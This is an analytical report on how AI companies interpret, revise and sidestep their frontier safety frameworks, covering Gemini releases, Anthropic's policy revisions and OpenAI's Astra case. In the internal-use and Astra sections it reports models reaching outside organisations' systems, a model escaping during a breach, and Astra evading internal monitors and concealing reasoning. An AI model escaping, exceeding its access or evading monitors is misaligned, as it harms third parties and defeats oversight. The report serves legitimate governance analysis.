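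### Gemini 2.5 Pro, "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, under the name Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. It called the model its most intelligent yet and opened it to free users of the Gemini app within days, but did not publish a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release an experiment to gather feedback and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google said it had already tested the model for safety.

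Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

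The "experimental" label may well have been honest, since a company can release a product while still expecting bugs, planning changes and wanting feedback. But the label did not limit who could use the model, and an unfinished model is about as useful to someone planning an attack as a finished one.

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, the March release would be an external deployment whatever the company called it, so the company would have to do the assessment before the release. The lawmakers' complaint about publication would still apply, because the framework sets no date for publishing a model card. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a company deploys a new frontier model. It counts making the model available to a third party as deployment, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that an experimental release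 fits this exception, but the argument would be weak for a free app open to everyone.

### Deep Think, a setting or a new model

On February 12, 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends more computing power on hard problems. According to IT Brief UK, Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, and researchers and companies could apply for early access through the API. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

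Google had promised a new assessment when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published one for the Deep Think upgrade. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

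The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. The scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because they compare a mode that uses extra computing power with the standard model. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series", so Google could treat it as a later version of a model it had already assessed.

In August 2025, Google published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Three months later, its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) called Deep Think "an optional setting". Either description can be accurate, but the promise was about performance, so Google should have assessed a large improvement whether it came from a new model or from longer reasoning. Its statement about further tests suggests that it did some of this work, but it had still given outsiders an evaluation of a weaker system as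 evidence about a stronger one.

xAI used a label of a different kind when it exempted Grok Code Fast 1 from its honesty threshold as a coding model. That label described what customers were supposed to do with the model, and did nothing to stop them from using it for something else.

### Use inside the company

In all these cases, the public could use the model and notice that a document was missing, but outsiders may not know that an internal model exists.

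Companies tied many safeguards to release because they were worried about malicious outsiders, who cannot misuse a model that only employees can access. OpenAI therefore requires its safeguards against biological misuse only before external deployment. Google DeepMind requires no extra safeguards against misuse by its own staff because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now.

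This reasoning does not work for a model that causes harm without a malicious user. Employees may give an internal model access to source code, computing clusters and other systems that no customer could reach, sometimes before its safety training is complete. The company can also benefit from an unreleased model by using it to speed up research, so a promise that takes effect at launch puts no pressure on a company that is willing to delay the launch.

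The frameworks deal with some of this:

- OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model that has reached Critical or that it forecasts will do so. For internal use of a High model, it requires security controls and, in cybersecurity only, the misalignment safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.
- In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal compliance, the company covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.
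- Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal uses, but does not require those safeguards for further development.
- Anthropic has to report on its riskiest internal models, but it can start using one before the report is due.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the public does not receive these summaries.

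According to eWeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that models had gained access to real organisations' systems during internal tests. One was an unreleased OpenAI model, so a commitment that took effect at launch would not have applied to it. The disputes over GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly about missing or late documents, and neither release is known to have caused severe harm. The internal tests, however, affected outside organisations that had not agreed to take part, which is a good reason to treat internal use as the most serious gap in scope.

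Adding "internal deployment" to a framework can still leave tests uncovered, because a company may not regard them as deployments. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. In November, it described separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If the controls on research are lighter, a company has a reason to keep classifying a model as research after employees have begun to rely on it. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. That rule applies whether OpenAI calls an internal run research or deployment.

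### Labels compared with access and ability

"Preview", "research" and "frontier" are convenient terms because a company can apply them quickly and knows in advance what will follow. They are poor triggers for the same reason, since the company can choose the label after working out what each one would require. A definition based on access asks who can use the model and which systems the model can reach. One based on ability asks what the model can do, however much compute the company used to train it. The two kinds of definition give different results in the cases above:

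| Case | Result if the label decides | Result if access and ability decide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No system card, because it was "not a frontier model" | Deployed on April 14. If it was weaker than a model OpenAI had already tested, a short report naming that model might be enough |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model card can wait until the "experimental" stage ends | Deployed on March 25, with a full assessment and report due that day |
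| Deep Think upgrade | The earlier evaluation still applies, because it is a setting | A new assessment, because subscribers could use a much stronger system |
| Unreleased model in an internal test | Nothing is due, because it is research | Safeguards are due before the test if the model is capable enough and can use tools |

GPT-4.1 is the only case where OpenAI might still have avoided most of the work. A definition based on ability should allow that, because repeating every test for a weaker model wastes time researchers could spend on a stronger one. But OpenAI would have had to name the tested model it was relying on, and critics could have challenged the comparison.

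A definition based only on which people had access would have missed the unreleased model, because they were all employees. The systems the model could reach mattered more. An exemption for models in sealed test environments should therefore apply only if the company has checked that the environment is sealed. OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 comes close to this kind of definition. It covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. The company estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which may tempt other companies to define their scope more narrowly.

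Definitions based on access and ability still need limits. If giving any outsider access counted as deployment, a company would have to finish its assessment before independent testers could help with it. Google DeepMind's exemption for trusted testers avoids that problem, but its term "small scale" is vague. The hypothetical company that gave a research preview to four hundred business customers could call its release small and private. Either a maximum number of users or a rule that nobody may use the model for ordinary work until the assessment is complete would remove the ambiguity.

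A model's ability is also harder to establish than who has access to it, because anyone can check whether a model is open to the public, but only the company can compare an internal model with its predecessors. A framework could therefore use access to decide when a duty begins and ability to decide how much testing that duty requires. Until a company had measured a new model's ability, it would have to treat the model as at least as capable as the strongest one it had tested.

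## Cases in which the commitment was rewritten or its exits were used

In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the companies did not change their frameworks but argued about what the wording covered. A company can also change the wording or use an exit already written into the text. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, and in August 2026 it found that a model might have crossed a threshold for which the framework still had no safeguards.

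### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

Anthropic based some of its early changes on experience. After the three-day delay to one round of tests, the company found that the extra time had improved its elicitation, and in version 2.0 it extended the testing interval from three months to six. The first policy had also called for tests that could establish a safety margin of sixfold growth in scale. Anthropic found that nobody could predict such a margin with confidence and said so in the new version.

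Both changes loosened the policy, and an outsider could follow the reasons for both. The reason for the longer interval is weaker, because a three-day delay is little evidence that the company needed another three months.

Version 2.1, of March 2025, mostly added to the policy. Anthropic created a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also promised to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

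Six weeks later, on May 14, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 of its policy, a revision it called minor. The standard sets how well a model's weights must be protected against theft once the model reaches the third AI safety level. Until then, the only insiders the policy had explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covers were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

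On May 22, eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Under the old footnote, the company would have had to defend the weights against a wider group of its own staff, hold the model back, or argue that the model did not need ASL-3. The exclusion may still have been sensible, since a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop. But Anthropic could have known that in March, when it previously revised the policy, and it instead made the change just before the standard first applied. Its summary of the revision described the new scope but gave no reason for it.

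Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. This counts in its favour, because a company that wanted only to avoid the standard could have used that doubt to keep the model at the lower level.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions required the company to stop if a model crossed a threshold before the next level of safeguards was ready. In version 3.0, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now keeps one list of measures it plans to take "regardless of what others do" and a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry.

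Anthropic gave three main reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company had expected other developers and governments to be persuaded to act once a model crossed a threshold, but its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade them.

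Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report on securing model weights, which described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its later safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It openly revised the commitment instead of circumventing it.

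Critics called the change a broken promise. Their case is stronger than Anthropic's account suggests, partly because Anthropic writes that it recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It published the commitment anyway, hoping that governments would coordinate by the time it mattered. The difficulty was therefore a known risk of the original promise, and a promise to stop is most useful when the safeguards are out of reach and rivals are still building.

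The three reasons also support different changes. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones, or to assume a model has crossed a threshold when in doubt, as Anthropic was already doing. The RAND finding is a reason to reconsider one security standard. Only the lack of action by governments and competitors bears directly on whether a company should pause alone. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would badly hurt the company and leave the world's risk about the same. That may be true, but it was also true in 2023.

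Holden Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that the old policy put pressure on staff to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If finding such capabilities could stop the company's main product, everyone involved has a reason to look for evidence against them. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to describe, in its public Risk Reports, any gap between its safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. Staff can admit to a gap more easily when doing so does not cancel a launch, but the admission then no longer holds back the model.

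The timing leaves it unclear whether Anthropic rewrote its commitment to escape an obligation. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned models able to automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. That obligation was clearly close, but Anthropic was already doing much of the work it would have required. It had promised a report on sabotage risks for any model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. The charge of escaping an obligation fits better with the higher safety levels, which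 Anthropic says it restructured "before we reach these higher levels".

### Five versions in five months

Anthropic has since made four smaller revisions, and they do not all point the same way.

- In version 3.1 (April 2), it clarified that its threshold for automated research refers to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and not to doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.
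- In version 3.2 (April 29), it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave the Trust power to approve its choice of reviewers.
- In version 3.3 (May 26), it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" and refined the rules for updates on individual models.
- Version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

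The sentence about pausing has no practical effect, since a company can stop work without permission from its own policy. It does show how much the policy has changed, because pausing used to follow from a test result and is now optional. Version 3.2 does strengthen the policy, by giving some control to people outside management. The change to the weapons threshold is the hardest to judge without comparing the two texts, because a threshold that follows the threat more closely may cover more models or fewer.

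Anthropic also moved some of its promises into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. By April 2, five weeks after publishing the roadmap, the company had met two of the goals. One was to launch a group of ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. The new goals are an improvement, but a company that chooses its own goals can easily pick some that it is about to meet.

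Anthropic's new policy, which dropped its promise to pause, was soon tested. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within days, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Its framework still included a commitment to halt, so it had to decide what "halt" meant.

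### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A model would have been rated Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. Since OpenAI then deployed only models that scored Medium or below, a High score for persuasion would have blocked a release.

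OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. Under the new framework, it tracks only risks that meet five criteria. One is that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, and said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

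The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that many problems of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the capability. He argued that a model that met the old Critical definition could surely do severe harm, and that OpenAI could at least have moved persuasion to its research categories, as it did with nuclear and radiological weapons.

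The public record does not show that a model was about to reach the persuasion threshold, so OpenAI's removal of the category looks more like a judgement about priorities than an escape. But OpenAI promises to publish test results only for the categories it tracks, so outsiders lost the ratings that would have shown whether a later model reached the old threshold.

Legal requirements brought the subject back into OpenAI's documents. The company's May 2026 governance framework, written for legal compliance, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes OpenAI's approach to this risk as exploratory and gives capability tiers only for the other three. A company can remove a category from a voluntary commitment on its own authority, but it must still address the subject if a regulator's list includes it.

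Other parts of the 2025 revision were corrections. OpenAI had been retesting models after adding safeguards and treating a low score as evidence of safety. It now called that approach flawed and promised to test each safeguard separately. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, judged the new text clearly better, especially for addressing misaligned models used inside the company. It also complained that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance, which left OpenAI committed to rather little. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the revision.

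### The Critical threshold and Astra

For each of its three tracked risks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes controls for High models in some detail but contains no Critical standard. OpenAI deferred that standard, writing that it expects "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

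The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 raised the question of whether an internal model had already passed that point. OpenAI evidently did not think so, since it later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. But it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

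On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capability in Astra, a separate model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a working attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, judged its safeguards sufficient, and released the model on September 3.

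| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | A restricted form of code execution, restored fairly quickly |
| August 7 | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra work that did, under monitoring |
| By August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, and the largest planned training run of that kind | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
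| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| September 3 | No pause on the release | Broad release of Astra, with limits on its advanced cyber abilities |

According to Fortune (2026), these measures marked the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. But the company never stopped all development of Astra.

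It is also unclear how much of the pause came from the framework. In OpenAI's September account, the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part. The company did not give the pause's start and end dates. If the pause began before August 7, the Astra finding could not have caused it.

### Whether OpenAI kept the commitment

OpenAI's best defence is that the framework requires a halt only "until" OpenAI has specified safeguards for a Critical model, and does not say that those safeguards must appear in the framework itself. On August 7, OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the weights and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, and it paused any work that did not comply. On this reading, OpenAI had specified the safeguards and could continue any work that met them.

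The text supports the defence in other ways. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in August OpenAI had only failed to rule out that its model had done so. When OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, which OpenAI applied. The sentence about updating the framework also states an expectation, so OpenAI broke no express promise by failing to update it.

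The case against OpenAI is that it was still putting the controls in place while development continued. It wrote on August 7 that it was "implementing" stricter controls, and on August 18 that since the Hugging Face breach in July it had defined stronger security requirements for its research and started to implement them. If a company can meet the condition by listing controls on the day it needs them, it only has to halt development while it writes the list. The order of the steps in the framework suggests that the purpose was instead to decide first what would be safe enough and then continue.

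A published standard would have made a difference to Astra's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. Monitoring that reasoning was one of the main safeguards for the model. OpenAI replied that the finding came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was otherwise better behaved. That may be a good answer, but OpenAI had not published in advance how much evasion would delay a launch. It had also published no such limit for jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

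OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite it announced on August 18. It was still working on a new framework in late September, and its November 18 post on managing frontier risk described its current practices without replacing the 2025 text. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

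On balance, OpenAI fulfilled much of the commitment's purpose, at considerable cost, but it read the most important words loosely. It slowed down, told the public and strengthened its safeguards. It did not halt development in the ordinary sense, and three months after the first Critical model's release, it still had not issued the update that was supposed to come before that model. The original text allowed this exit because it made the length of the halt depend on a document that only OpenAI could write.

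### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Another exit in OpenAI's framework depends on its competitors. Under section 4.3, if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own in that area. It may do so only if it:

- assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
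- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

The argument for such a clause is reasonable. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent little harm and mainly inconvenience its customers. The danger arises when two companies have such clauses and each responds to the other.

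Suppose Company A blocks 95% of harmful requests and Company B blocks 90%. Both have adopted only the conditions on overall risk and public acknowledgement:

1. A confirms that B's safeguards are weaker, lowers its own to 85% and announces the change.
2. B reads the announcement, confirms that A is now weaker, and goes down to 80%.
3. A goes down to 75%, and so on.

The condition on overall risk does little to stop them, because each company measures its step against the risk that the other has already created. If both companies consider any increase under 5% too small to matter, each can keep taking steps that raise the total by 4%, and ten such steps raise it by about 48%. The public acknowledgement may speed up these steps, since it gives the rival the confirmation it needs.

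The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops the two companies from taking turns lowering their safeguards. Company A can go from 95% to 91% because Company B is at 90%. B then cannot use its own clause because A's safeguards are still stronger, so the companies end up at 91% and 90%.

That protection depends on having one measure of strength, but real safeguards come in several kinds. Suppose A's model refuses 90% of harmful requests and its monitoring catches 60% of the rest, while B's model refuses 60% and its monitoring catches 90% of the rest. Each lets through 4%. Each company can then drop its weaker safeguard and still claim to be more protective than the other on the one it kept, though it now lets through 10%. Companies could avoid this by comparing the share of harmful requests that gets through all their safeguards combined.

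The developer with the weakest safeguards also matters more than the nearest rival. If a third company openly releases the weights of a comparable model, users can remove its refusals, and almost any safeguards A and B keep would be more protective. Both could then greatly weaken their safeguards without breaking any condition. OpenAI's clause also does not require it to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

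OpenAI does not appear to have used section 4.3. The clause requires a public acknowledgement, and the absence of one is fairly good evidence. OpenAI defended the Astra release by arguing that its safeguards were sufficient in themselves. But a rival's weak safeguards could still lower OpenAI's standard in an ordinary review, without any announcement. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not clearly apply to that judgement.

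Anthropic deals with the same problem through the two lists in version 3.0. The first contains measures that it plans to take whatever others do, so competitors cannot directly weaken them. The second, the industry list, contains stricter measures that do not bind Anthropic while the rest of the industry ignores them. OpenAI would have to confirm a rival's conduct and announce its response before relaxing a safeguard under section 4.3. Anthropic need not do either for the measures on the second list, because it never committed to carry them out alone.

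### Who may change the text

The companies' amendment clauses put few obstacles in the way of a revision.

| Document | Who decides | When the company must publish the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation; the board may reverse it | No date in the amendment clause |
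| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The legal department runs the process; board committees oversee material changes | Within 30 days after a material change, with reasons |

Anthropic's clause has the strongest approval process, but only the clause in OpenAI's legal document expressly requires the company to publish its reasons. None of the three clauses requires advance notice. Under the governance framework, OpenAI could apply a new text for a month before the public sees it.

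OpenAI also promised to review the Preparedness Framework "at least once a year". It may have done so by April 2026 and decided to change nothing. A company can fulfill a duty to review, unlike a duty to update, without changing the text, so outsiders can't tell from the text whether the review took place. The unchanged framework lacked the one standard that OpenAI would need four months later.

### Learning from evidence or removing an obligation

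A developer should change its framework when it learns something, and sometimes it learns that a rule was too strict. Whether a change loosens or tightens the framework therefore cannot settle whether the change was honest. The direction is more informative when considered with the timing of the change and the reasons for it.

| Change | Was the obligation about to apply? | Direction | Reasons given |
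|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer testing interval, 2024 | It already applied, and Anthropic had just missed it | Weaker | Extra time had produced better tests |
| Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders, 2025 | Yes, within eight days | Weaker | None in the summary of the change |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion, 2025 | No public sign of it | Weaker | Five published criteria, which critics thought it had misapplied |
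| OpenAI's separate tests of safeguards, 2025 | Not a particular obligation | Stronger | The old method was flawed |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | Close for some thresholds | Weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting | A long public explanation |

The change to insider security looks worst on these facts, although it was by far the smallest. It weakened a safeguard shortly before that safeguard applied, and the reason for the change did not depend on anything new. Version 3.0 reduced Anthropic's commitments far more, but the company explained the changes at length and published the report it owed on its latest model before making them.

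Advance notice would be the most useful evidence for outsiders trying to tell why a company rewrote its commitment. A company that has learned something about its tests can usually wait a month before the new text applies, but one that needs the new text for a model it is about to release cannot wait without delaying the model. The companies gave almost no notice in these cases. Anthropic dated both version 2.2 and version 3.0 as effective on the day it announced them, and OpenAI published its 2025 framework on the date printed on its cover.

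A company's reasons for changing a commitment are easier to check when they rest on public facts. Anyone can read the RAND report or see whether Congress has passed a law. A claim that a new threshold tracks a threat more closely is much harder to check, unless the company also shows how its recent models would score under both the old and new thresholds.

A reader who compared only the published versions would miss the Astra case, because OpenAI changed no text. The obligation lost much of its force because it depended on a standard the company had not written. To catch such failures, an outsider has to keep a list of everything a company has said it will specify later, and check that list each time a new model approaches a threshold.

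## Studies that score the frameworks and track compliance

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how common weak clauses are and how often companies keep their promises, which individual disputes can't show. They applied the same questions to every company, or to every part of one framework. Some score the wording, and others score what the companies have done.

### What the wording lets a company do

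Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what OpenAI's framework makes possible and for whom. They used affordance theory, which studies how an object's design shapes what people do with it, and labelled each passage with a verb. "Allow" is neutral, "encourage" and "discourage" favour or disfavour an action, and "request" marks an action that is sought but that people can still avoid. Only "demand" and "refuse" mark provisions that people cannot circumvent.

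Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They rated the framework as requesting some evaluation in three categories, requesting some research in another three, and only allowing evaluation in the other 18. It demands evaluation in none of them. They also rated the powers of the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. Only one passage received either of the two strongest ratings, "demand" and "refuse". Under that passage, the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so they rated the framework as refusing the group any means of blocking the chief executive.

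This method is good at finding passages that let a company waive a safeguard that another passage seems to guarantee, but some of the ratings are doubtful. Coggins and colleagues find no "demand" in the framework, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary framework could pass that test, and if a PDF cannot compel an evaluation, it is hard to see how it can refuse anyone a veto. They also treat OpenAI's removal of its "low" and "medium" risk levels as encouraging the release of models with Medium capabilities. "Allowing" seems more accurate, since OpenAI said it removed the levels because they had played no part in running the framework.

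In December 2025, another team scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best of its rivals on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, using only existing practices. The team also found the frameworks so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

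### Putting thresholds into a common unit

Outsiders also struggle to compare companies whose thresholds measure different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies' policies treat cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the additional harm the model would lead to, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyberattack threshold.

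Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for every company and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter ones. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the unit is expected harm per year, which they calculate for each route of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without the model's help, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They then multiply that difference by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for a model that any paying customer can use, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if the company releases the weights.

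Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, which adds $250 million for a total of $450 million. If the common threshold is $100 million, the added harm is far above it. The company then restricts access to vetted customers. An exposure factor of 0.5 reduces the added harm to $125 million, which is still above the threshold, but a factor of 0.3 reduces it to $75 million, and the company has no obligation under the threshold.

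The result in this example depends on who chooses the exposure factor, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weakest on how well restricted access works. They present all their values as illustrations. Even their starting figure is rough. They estimate annual cybercrime damage worldwide at about $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would argue about the inputs instead of the wording. That is still an improvement, because an auditor can ask for the evidence behind a number.

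For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure. For automated AI research, they proposed replacing expected harm with a measure of the pace of AI progress, which involves setting a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. They think this threshold is workable now and covers the language of all three companies. The baseline is likely to be its weak point, because if a company can update it every year, a gradual acceleration may never count as a break.

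### Checking promises against public evidence

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Nine more had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

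Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this is less agreement than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Anthropic second with 80%. Apple, the last company to sign, got 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies 40.7%.

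Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is inconsistent with its company scores.) METR found that eleven of twelve safety frameworks covered model weight security. The two groups of companies only partly overlap, and METR's count is a year more recent, but companies seem more willing to promise this protection than to show evidence of it. They also have a good reason to withhold details of their defences, since these would help someone steal the weights.

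Two of the scoring rules would make circumvention hard to see. Companies that made no models for generating sound or images received full marks for labelling such content, which partly explains why that commitment had the highest average score, 92.2%. A company could therefore score well by staying outside a commitment's scope. To treat every company alike, Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Under this rule, a company that set up a safety test and then found a way around it would keep its point.

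### A panel that graded nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that leading companies were retreating from their safety promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. For this edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score out of 4.3.

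The table compares the results with those in the previous December's *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) for the five graded companies that had published frameworks.

| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
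| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework grade went up. The reviewers also credited the company with detailed definitions and outside reviews of its risk reports, and in a single grade these can outweigh a lost promise. This seriously limits the grades' use for detecting circumvention, because a company can delete the one clause that would have stopped a launch and still keep its grade by improving other parts of its framework. Some of the rise may also have come from the addition of a panel member, but outsiders cannot check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

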